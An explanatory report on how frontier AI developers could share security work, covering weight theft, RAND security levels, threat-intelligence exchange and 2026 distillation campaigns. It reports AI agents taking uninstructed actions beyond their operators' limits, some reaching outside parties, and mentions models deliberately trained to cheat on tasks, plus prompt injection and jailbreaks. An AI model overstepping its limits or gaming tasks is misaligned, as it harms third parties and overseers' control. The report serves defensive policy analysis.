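# Shared security and incident response among frontier AI developers

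## What frontier developers protect, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which they share some safety and security information. Otherwise, each company handles its own security. Shared security is the idea that a common body could do part of this work and that the companies could respond together when an incident affects more than one of them. A common body is any organisation that performs a security function for several frontier developers. How much shared security would help depends on what the companies hold and who wants it.

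### The assets

Most of the attention goes to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, calls them the crown jewels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief pays only the running costs and can use the model without its maker's safeguards or monitoring. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which helps defenders a little because a copy is slow to move and fairly easy to notice while it is being transferred out.

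Training methods are harder to guard. They consist of code, design choices and know-how, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. These are spread across documents, chat channels and people's heads, and some fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop behind that study thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods is roughly equivalent to tripling computing power for a thief who has the chips and engineers to use them. A thief without those can still sell the methods to someone better equipped. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into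 OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on frontier companies' security.

Companies also run models that the public never sees. Some lack safeguards so that researchers can measure what the models can do without them. Others are deliberately trained to misbehave, such as by cheating on their tasks, so that researchers can study the behaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for guarding the riskier of these models more heavily than the public ones, since they may be the most dangerous models a company has and outsiders scrutinise them least. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to Anthropic's systems to reach Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day its limited release began.

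Developers also protect customer data, which includes the questions, documents and source code that people and businesses send to a model, and the private data some of them use to adapt one. A leak of this data harms people outside the company. Because of privacy duties, developers are less free to share it with anyone else than any other asset, even while investigating a break-in.

Developers protect logs and credentials because intruders can use them to reach the other assets. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that open a system. Logs record who accessed what and when. An intruder who can read the logs learns how defenders monitor the system, and may be able to remove all record of their own activity if they can also edit them.

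### The attackers

Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. The better groups employ experienced professionals and keep their own attack infrastructure, but their budgets are limited, and they may move on if a target is too hard.

States have more patience than other attackers, as well as more money. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, many of whom reported that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most state groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The number of known break-ins at AI companies is therefore a poor guide to how many states have tried or succeeded.

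Insiders already have access. An employee may take a bribe, give in to extortion, hold a grudge, or have joined on behalf of someone else. Many leaks require no ill will. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human sources as their highest concern, and much of their worry was about staff talking too freely at conferences and parties.

Rivals can imitate a model without breaking in or obtaining its weights. In a distillation attack, a company queries a competitor's model on a mass scale, against its terms of use, and trains its own model on the answers. The imitation can gain a good deal of ability that was expensive to develop. Each query may look like a customer's. In 2024, RAND listed distillation among 38 ways to steal or mimic a model, though its experts agreed mainly that they were uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

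In 2026 developers had to add their own products to the list of threats. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often for hours and with little supervision. On 16 October three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for handling what this report calls control incidents. In a control incident an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. The agencies write "SI control incident" because an executive order directs them to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the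 target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The definition depends heavily on the word "uninstructed". If an outsider hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed, and the case is an attack by that outsider. A security team looking at the first strange log entries will often not know whether the agent acted without instructions or followed an outsider's commands.

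Such cases are not rare. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The co-founder thinks the true number is probably above 80. A security vendor has some reason to count generously, but even the disclosed cases are frequent enough to be a regular part of developers' security work.

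### Five levels of protection

People in the field mostly use RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well a company guards its weights. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each class with the level of protection that would probably stop it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
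| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

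The attackers frontier developers face could range in capability from a hobbyist who spends a weekend trying leaked passwords on a company's login page to an intelligence service that gets its own recruit hired, tampers with hardware on its way to the data centre, and waits two years for both to produce results.

Each security level (SL) includes the protections of the levels below it. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, far fewer people can access the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5, which RAND judged unattainable in 2024, keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they serve users. RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the attackers it is meant for. Brass-Gershovich and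 colleagues have since built a matching scale for protecting training methods, and a company may reasonably be at a higher level on one scale than on the other.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic. This estimate is a commentator's reading of public documents, not an audit. If it is right, the companies can expect to withstand criminals and their own disgruntled staff, but not the routine operations of a major intelligence agency. The leading states can run more than a hundred such operations a year. The experts behind the scale did not agree on how much protection the upper levels provide. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others said that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

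The levels also describe one operation against one company. An attacker who would accept any developer's frontier model gets several tries. If an operation had a one-in-twenty chance of success against each of six developers, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one developer lost its weights would be about 26 per cent.

### What a security team does all day

The work falls into prevention, monitoring and response.

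Prevention reduces the number of people and programs that can do damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* lists the usual principles. Under least privilege, each person and program gets only the access the job requires. The most sensitive operations require two or more administrators to act together, so that one bribed or careless employee cannot carry them out alone. Defence in depth uses several barriers, assuming that some will fail.

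Monitoring starts from the same assumption. The team collects logs, works out what normal use looks like, and investigates departures from it, such as an account that suddenly reads thousands of files from an unfamiliar device. It also searches for indicators, which are traces of an attack such as an internet address, a pattern of account names, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Indicators are part of threat intelligence, which also covers attackers and their methods. A team can search only for indicators it knows about, and an indicator that one company discovers is just as useful to another the next day.

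Response begins once a finding is confirmed. In an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services gives the standard sequence as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident work. If an employee's password is stolen, for example, the team confirms that the login was not the employee's, disables the account and cuts off the machines it touched. It then looks for any other access the intruder left behind, restores clean systems, and examines why the password worked. Saul argues that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. With an agent, for instance, the team may have to pause other copies of the same model because they could share the fault that caused the first incident.

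### Sharing, reporting and responding

Three activities that cross a company's walls often go under one name. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the FMF also presented at the NIST workshop in May 2026, separates them like this:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
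| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | Immediately, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

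A developer shares information when it warns competitors about a new trick for stealing passwords. It reports an incident when it gives a government agency a legally required notice that an intruder has used the trick to copy customer files. It responds to the incident when it locks the intruder out. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began sharing information under a voluntary agreement in March 2025.

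Rules go wrong when their drafters treat warning competitors, reporting to regulators and getting help with an incident as one thing. If a warning to competitors automatically counts as a report to the regulator, company lawyers will clear fewer warnings, and other developers will lose early notice of threats. A duty to report every near-miss produces so many filings that the serious ones get lost. When the deadline is too short for companies to finish investigating but the report requires complete findings, the authority gets a guess. A government that makes reporting compulsory may also believe it has arranged help with incidents, when it has only required companies to tell it about them.

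The FMF has an interest in narrow definitions because its members would file the reports. The FMF itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its workshop slides (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Its point about discouraging warnings still seems sound. Its argument for narrow thresholds is weaker, because a regulator that is told only about clear disasters depends on the companies' goodwill to learn what came before them.

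In practice, documents mix these categories. The agencies' October practices, as The National Law Review summarises them, use the single heading "Report" for legally required notices to government, voluntary accounts of near-misses, and the timelines and transcripts that a developer should give to the victims of its agent. In the FMF's terms, these are reporting, sharing and response respectively, and each needs different protections and a different speed.

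Older industries often share threat information through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member-run body that collects and distributes it for one industry. American banks, electricity companies and hospitals each have one. A bank that spots a fraudulent website sends the address to the center, whose analysts check it, remove whatever would identify the bank, and pass it to the other members to block. Members still defend their own networks, and the ISAC does not regulate them or respond to incidents for them.

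### Each company sees a part

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important measure for AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states. The paper argues that a few private companies face state attackers that none of them can handle alone. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to those companies. The paper discloses which recommendations could bring Irregular business, and sharing is not among those it lists.

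A patient attacker might send fake recruiters to two engineers at each of five companies, or spread a distillation campaign's queries over thousands of accounts at several developers, keeping the volume at each too low to prompt a closer look. Each security team would see a few odd events and close the case. Someone with the records from all the companies would recognize a campaign and could warn the companies that the attacker had not yet reached.

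Incident files contain a lot of information that frontier developers hide from each other. To explain why a trace matters, a developer may have to reveal which customer the attacker targeted, how its own detection works and where the gaps are, or that an unreleased model exists and what it can do. The people best able to use a warning work for the competitors who would gain most from the rest of the file.

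## Which security work can be shared and which stays with each company

Security work consists of separate jobs, and a company can share some of them without sharing the rest. A developer that keeps its incident files from competitors may still want their warnings, a few extra investigators during a serious incident, and an outside opinion of a supplier.

FIRST (2019), the international association of incident response teams, already publishes a catalogue of the services such teams can offer, and doesn't expect any team to offer them all. CERT.br (2019), Brazil's national response team, lists the catalogue's main headings, including monitoring and detection, incident management (which covers forensics and coordination), vulnerability management and situational awareness. Frontier developers need a few more because they also have to protect model weights and keep foreign intelligence services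 from recruiting their employees, and someone may have to stop their AI agents.

### Eleven functions and five questions

Eleven functions cover most of the security work. The most familiar are collecting threat intelligence and monitoring company networks. Detection rules tell monitoring software when to raise an alarm, such as when an account opens a weights file from an unregistered laptop. Vulnerability coordination means telling a program's maker and its users about a newly found flaw in an order that lets them repair it before attackers learn of it. Incident coordination is needed when several companies have trouble at once, so that one doesn't alert the intruder while another is still tracing the break-in. Forensics reconstructs what an intruder did from the traces left behind. In adversarial testing, authorized testers try to break in. Staff vetting and supplier checks establish whether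 a person or a firm should have access. Custody means holding the weights and the keys that decrypt them. The last function is the power to shut systems down, from cutting off one customer to taking a whole model offline.

Five questions help to decide where each function belongs.

1. *Does its value grow with the number of contributors?* A list of attackers' addresses gets better with every company that adds to it. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes a sharing centre for developers, data centre operators and national security agencies, gives this as its reason: each company gets to see attacks that only others have seen so far. A vault for model weights protects them no better because a competitor's weights are in it too.
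2. *Does it need standing access to secrets?* Standing access stays open between incidents, so an attacker can steal it on any day of the year.
3. *Must someone act within minutes?* An intruder with a working login can start copying at once. Whoever has to move that fast needs authority, and also needs to know what else will break.
4. *Who is liable for a mistake?* If an outsider cuts off a paying customer by error, the customer complains to the developer. The party that decides should normally be the one that pays.
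5. *Would one failure hit every member?* If six companies automatically install the same faulty rule, all six have the fault.

| Function | Value grows with contributors? | Standing access to secrets? | Minutes matter? | Who answers for a mistake? | One failure hits all? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Strongly | No | Sometimes | Recipient, for acting on it | A false warning reaches all | Common body |
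| Detection rules | Yes | No | Rarely | Company that switches the rule on | Yes, if installation is automatic | Common drafts, company tests |
| Watching networks | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Company | Yes | Company |
| Coordinating vulnerabilities | Yes | Only to the list of unrepaired flaws | Rarely | Software maker for the repair, coordinator for leaks | Yes, if the list leaks | Common body |
| Coordinating incidents | Yes, if several are affected | No | Within the hour | Each company for its own systems | Little | Common body |
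| Forensics | Somewhat | No, but deep access for a time | For saving evidence | Company, and investigator for spoiled evidence | Little, if access ends with the case | Split |
| Adversarial testing | Somewhat | No, but deep access for a time | No | Tester, for damage outside the agreed limits | Yes, if one place keeps all the findings | Common methods, separate tests |
| Staff vetting | Little | To personal data | No | Employer | A false entry bars someone everywhere | Company decides, state helps |
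| Supplier checks | Yes | No | No | Each buyer | Yes, if all trust one bad check | Common check, company decides |
| Custody of weights and keys | No | Yes | When a key leaks | Company | Yes, severely | Company |
| Power to shut down | No | Yes, to the controls | Yes | Company | Yes | Company |

Checking suppliers is perhaps the most neglected of the tasks that are easy to share. Developers that buy from the same firm can rely on one thorough inspection instead of each sending the same questionnaire, and each can still decide what to do about the result. A common body is also well suited to coordinating work on vulnerabilities, though attackers would want to steal its list of unrepaired flaws.

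Model weights and shutdown powers fail nearly every test for sharing. The Frontier Model Forum says that the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff mainly lead incident response. Gekker and colleagues add that someone must have clear authority in advance to isolate a system or pause the adaptation of a model. An outsider with that authority over six developers could do great damage by making one mistake or acting on a forged alarm.

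It is worth having outsiders do adversarial testing, but each company's test should stay separate. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that government testers can use classified knowledge of foreign states' methods to imitate their attacks. It describes a government test of a US civilian agency that ran for eight months, while commercial tests typically last two to three. Developers may still refuse government testing for fear of exposing trade secrets or attracting regulators. The paper suggests starting with exercises in which the company's defenders watch the testers and adjust their alarms as they go. Companies can safely pool testing methods and anonymised lessons, but pooling the full reports would put instructions for breaking into each company in one place.

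### Network monitoring, staff vetting and forensics

Network monitoring seems well suited to sharing. Attackers work at night and on weekends, so monitoring has to run around the clock, which is expensive to staff. A team watching six networks might also notice a campaign that looks like random activity on any one of them.

Monitoring is hard to separate from response. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines such a centre as the focal point for detection, analysis and response. An outside team that could only monitor would have to reach someone at the company and explain what it had seen. A team that could also respond would need powerful accounts in every member's network, and a state attacker would target those accounts first. Outsiders also know less about what is normal at each company, so they would find it harder to tell whether a researcher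 who copies two terabytes of data at 3 a.m. is stealing it or working to a deadline.

Companies can get much of the benefit of sharing logs by sharing detection rules instead. The common body sends out a rule, each company runs it on its own logs, and the company reports back only the matches or the number of matches. This does not help if a company's own monitoring is poor or if its administrators are the threat. For such cases, the Frontier Model Forum recommends independent reviews that look for evidence of a break-in. The reviewer needs access only during the review.

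With staff vetting, much of the useful information is in government files. An ordinary commercial check covers criminal records and past employment, as Gekker and colleagues note, and so misses debts that someone could exploit or contacts with a foreign service. They cite North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the US government to help:

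- It could grant security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles. These require US citizenship, a serious limit in a field that relies heavily on researchers born abroad.
- It could run a tailored investigation without a clearance and give the company the findings. The responsible agency would need new legal powers for this.
- It could check names against security databases and return a pass or a fail.

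Screening workers against databases has precedents at American ports and chemical plants. At the plants, it identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. This is weak evidence that screening would work at AI companies, because an engineer recently recruited by a foreign intelligence service may not appear in any database. According to the study, such checks can also flag innocent people because of outdated information and miss people who act from greed or carelessness.

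A common body would add little to the screening of job applicants, and it could do harm. If six employers kept a joint file on doubtful applicants, one false entry could shut a person out of the field, and the person might never learn why. Employers can share evidence of fraud, such as a forged passport or a photograph used under four names, as they would other threat intelligence. Each employer still makes its own hiring decisions, which it has to defend under employment law.

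Each company has to collect its own forensic evidence, but companies can share the specialists who analyze it. In the first minutes, someone must save the logs and copy a machine's memory before anyone restarts it, and only the company can reliably do that. The analysis takes days or weeks. Few people know both machine learning and security well, according to Gekker and colleagues, and an investigation into whether someone tampered with training data requires both. It makes little sense for six companies each to keep such people on standby for rare events. The US Defense Department already runs a body that gives its contractors free forensics and malware analysis, as Mitch and colleagues report.

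The objection to sharing investigators is that they see nearly everything and may be working for a competitor next month. A company that worries about this will call them late or never. It would help if investigators could take away the intruder's tools for study but not the company's own data, and if their accounts expired when the case closed. With those limits, the analytical half of forensics looks like one of the better things to share.

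### Five degrees of pooling

A shared organization can take on these functions in steps, each building on the last. The first three steps are easiest to compare by following a single alert through each.

Suppose that at 2:10 one morning, monitoring software at Company A flags an engineer's account because someone is using it from a rented server in a country she has never visited. The night shift calls her, disables the account, ends its open sessions and learns that she typed her password and one-time code into a fake copy of the company's login page the previous afternoon. This takes half an hour, and no outsider could have done it faster.

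**A message hub** forwards warnings and does little else. At five o'clock Company A posts the address of the fake page and of the rented server. Company B searches its records and finds that one of its employees also visited the page. At Company C the warning arrives among forty others, and nobody reads it until noon. The hub is cheap and needs no access to anyone's systems, but each member has to work out alone which messages matter. Mitch and colleagues warn that a team given more information than it can process may miss the part that would have stopped an attack.

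**An analysis centre** employs people to do that sorting, as an ISAC does. Its analysts remove Company A's name and check whether the rented server also hosts legitimate sites, which a careless block would cut off. They notice that the fake page's registration matches that of two pages from an earlier warning. They use the pattern to find several more addresses that the attacker has prepared but not yet used, and they send out a rule that covers them all. Company D can now block a page before any of its staff receive the link.

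The drawback is that members have to trust the centre with knowing who had the incident. They also have to find it useful. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, only 17 per cent of practitioners named this kind of sharing organisation as their main source of threat information. A centre can be worth having without being anyone's main source, but the figure is a reason to ask developers what they want before hiring analysts.

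**An on-call response team** can enter a member's systems when the member asks. Company B now finds that the intruder has been reading its code for three nights, and its own team is too small to deal with the intrusion and keep monitoring its systems. The shared team works under contracts that both sides signed months ago and uses temporary accounts. It finds that the intruder added a second login key, which would have kept working after Company B changed the password. With Company B's consent, the team asks Company A whether it has looked for such a key. Company A has not, and when it checks, it finds one. Each company still decides what to disconnect, and Company B deletes the temporary accounts when the case ends.

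A shared incident response team is useful only if it has enough people. If an attacker targets six developers in one week, all six will call, and a team that can handle only one case at a time will have to choose whom to help.

**A managed monitoring service** watches members' networks continuously. It might have seen the odd logins at both companies on the first night and connected them. But it would need standing access to those networks, which is what makes monitoring hard to share. Members would also come to depend on the service, because a company that has let its own night shift go cannot leave at short notice.

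**A common custodian of secrets** holds weights or keys for several developers, perhaps at a specially built site. The difficulty of reaching SL5 is a serious argument for this. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. One site for six companies would cost less than six sites. But it would also give the most capable attackers a single target, and it is uncertain whether strong internal separation could make up for that.

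For now, the third degree looks like the sensible place to stop. Up to that degree, members open their systems case by case and can withdraw without rebuilding their own defences. The fourth and fifth degrees have real benefits, but developers would have to accept new ongoing risks before anyone had shown that the less demanding arrangements are inadequate.

### Which measures experts ranked highest

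In their July 2026 study, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues tried to rank measures of this kind. The "more than 20" participants formed three small groups. Five of the 30 people invited to scoping interviews took part, and their interviews helped researchers draw up 60 candidate projects. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing initiatives with the same aim.

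The study converted the five marks into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single top mark outweighs nine marks of 4. It then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Incident response playbooks, which are written plans for who does what in each kind of incident, ranked third for cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness list left out an auditing project that already appeared under importance, and including it would move both items down one place.

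The entry for sharing merges three projects with different scores. Its second place comes from government passing threat intelligence to the companies, which scored 46.75 for importance, just behind a national deterrence strategy at 46.89. Its sixth place comes from guidance on incident reporting. The third project, a sharing organisation such as an ISAC for AI, came seventh for importance, with 37.89, and scored only 0.08 for cost-effectiveness, against 1.00 for the playbooks. Citing the second place as support for a new sharing organisation therefore overstates the case.

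Playbooks rank highly because their importance score was divided by a small number, which combines effort and existing efforts. The importance score itself, 11.50, was the second lowest of the 20 projects whose scores the paper prints. Working back from the published figures, the ISAC's importance was divided by a number about 40 times as large. Part of the gap is probably effort, since founding an institution is harder than writing a plan. Any remainder comes from the count of existing efforts. The formula assumes that all efforts with the same aim divide the value equally, which is a poor fit for a sharing body. One body with all six developers in it would probably be worth far more than three bodies with two each. The ISAC's score of 0.08 is therefore poor evidence of its value, though it may fairly reflect the labour involved.

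The authors' commercial interests affect some rankings more than others. Two of the three authors from Irregular co-founded the firm and own part of it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which builds tools for monitoring AI agents and could gain from the chapter on agents. RAND, which employs four of the authors, ran a review meant to offset these interests. The reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome and received the full disclosure beforehand. RAND asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The review is a reasonable safeguard, though it cannot undo choices made in designing the workshop. Specifications for adversarial testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and that result needs the most caution because Irregular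 sells such testing. The disclosure does not list playbooks or sharing among the recommendations that could bring the firm business.

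## How threat intelligence passes between competing developers

Threat intelligence benefits more than any other security work from having several contributors, and six frontier developers already exchange some of it. The difficulties are mostly practical. A company that detects an attack has to warn the others while they can still act, without revealing its own secrets or its customers' data. Removing sensitive information takes time and may also remove details the others need.

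### One warning from start to finish

Suppose Developer A's monitoring software flags 400 accounts that may belong to a distillation attack. Each account asks the model to explain, step by step, how it would solve a coding problem. No single request looks odd, but the accounts were all opened within two weeks, share nine payment cards, and go quiet at the same minute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes similar signs in traffic that the company traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

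An analyst cuts the case file down to what may leave the company. She deletes names, email addresses and customer documents, as well as the threshold that set off the alarm, because an attacker who learned it could stay just below it. The requests concentrate on one new feature, and naming it would show competitors where to look but also what is worth copying. The card numbers would be the best way to find the same customer elsewhere, but they are personal data, and scrambling them hides little because a computer can scramble every likely number and compare the results. She leaves out both the feature and the card numbers, and keeps 60 internet addresses, the pattern in the account names, a paraphrase of the request and the hours of activity.

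The sender labels the warning so that recipients may use it inside their own companies but not pass it on, then uploads it to a server that the other members' software checks every few minutes.

Developer B's software searches three months of its own logs and finds 22 of the 60 addresses. These matches alone prove little, because distillers often buy access from resellers, and Anthropic found that resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. B's team therefore looks for accounts that match on address, naming pattern and hours of activity together, and finds 130.

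B can close these accounts, demand proof of identity, or leave them open for a while to learn more. It can also subtly alter its answers to make them less useful as training data, an option from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Altering answers makes mistakes worse, because an honest customer under suspicion gets poorer answers and no notice to appeal against. B also has to choose quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

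On Wednesday, B reports that 130 accounts matched and that three of the addresses belong to a university. A withdraws those three addresses, and the other members delete them. Such feedback is also the main benefit to the sender. Anthropic attributed some campaigns more confidently because industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

### Formats and labels

Ordinary monitoring software can't search for a threat described only in prose, so many exchanges use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard that describes an attack as a set of linked records. An indicator record contains a pattern to search for, such as an internet address, and the dates when it is valid. Other records describe the attacker or the campaign. A receiver can use a "sighting" record to report that it found the pattern and how often, which gives the sender feedback in machine-readable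 form.

Members exchange STIX records using a protocol called TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). A server holds collections of these records, and each member's software logs in over an encrypted connection and requests any new ones.

The labels usually come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
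|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the receiver's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The three agencies marked their distillation advisory TLP:CLEAR, which allows public sharing. Developer A's warning would be marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the recipient's organization, because TLP:AMBER would let a developer that also sells cloud computing pass the warning to its clients.

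STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, was designed for attacks on computers and fits attacks on models badly. Software can find a known internet address by exact match, but this fails for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, because an attacker can reword it and keep its meaning. A jailbreak may also work on one developer's model and fail on another's. The receiver would want to know which model version it worked on, which safeguards were running and how often it succeeded, and STIX has no standard fields for these. Distillation is also hard to describe, because it is a pattern across thousands of requests that are each harmless alone. STIX allows extensions, so six companies could agree on extra records for prompts and models. Until they do, the most useful part of such a warning goes into a free-text field for a person to read.

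TLP governs who may see a warning but not what they may do with it. A competitor could obey an amber label and still use the warning to improve its product. Training makes this worse, because a company that has trained a model on a shared example can't simply delete it from the model, and the model might repeat it to the public. Developers that want to limit use as well as access need a contract.

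### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have signed an information-sharing agreement, which the FMF made public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers only members, and Google takes part through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Before the announcement, the FMF spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. It also tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on attackers.

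Members may share three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* in models. These include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share likely attackers, their methods and indicators.
- *Capabilities of concern*, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

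The third category goes well beyond ordinary threat intelligence, such as a bank's warning to other banks about a fraudster, because it reveals what a developer's next model can do.

The contract then limits recipients to nine uses, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its brief of May 2026.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do with the information |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection, compile indicators and profile attackers |
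| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for example by generating examples that close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
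| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

Most of these are easy to tell apart from product work, but safe development is not, because a model that resists jailbreaks is also easier to sell to customers such as banks. The FMF's published description doesn't mention any audit of how members use the information they receive, so compliance seems to depend on the contract and on members' wish to keep receiving warnings.

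The results are hard to judge. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information in the covered categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for biology and hacking prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. It planned to try sharing with non-member frontier companies. In its May brief, the FMF called the first year promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms.

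Neither publication includes any figures. They don't report how many warnings members sent, whether all six members sent any, how many hours passed between detection and warning, how often a receiver found a match, or how often a warning was wrong. The FMF could publish most of these numbers in aggregate without naming an attacker or embarrassing a member. Without them, there is evidence that competitors have agreed to share information and have shared some, but not that the sharing has stopped any attacks.

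### Distillation in 2026

More is public about the intelligence developers share on distillation than on any other subject. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published material about distillation attacks that they blamed on Chinese firms. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

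On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, treated this as an announcement by the companies, but Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the FMF's brief the following month does not mention distillation. According to ASIS International, the White House science adviser alleged in a memo in the same month that the copying campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

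The agencies' advisory followed in September. It names six Chinese companies and describes how they spread their requests across several developers, cloud platforms and resellers so that none of these would see the whole campaign. One of its three immediate recommendations is to compare activity across all of them. The FMF's membership doesn't include them all. The campaigns also used Grok, whose developer is not a member, and neither are the independent resellers.

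On 30 September OpenAI published its own warning, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt to extract the internal reasoning that the company withholds from users. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July, so a developer that relied on public reports would have learned of the method about twelve weeks after its first use. A private channel is supposed to remove this kind of delay.

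Whether any of this is security work is disputed. Anthropic argues that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if the copier releases the model for anyone to download. Its account includes no test of how a distilled model behaves. Meserole, who directs the FMF, goes further in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), telling a committee of Congress that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would work without a parallel effort against distillation. That seems too strong, because he also told the committee that criminals and state-linked groups already misuse frontier models, so safeguards on the originals stop only some of them.

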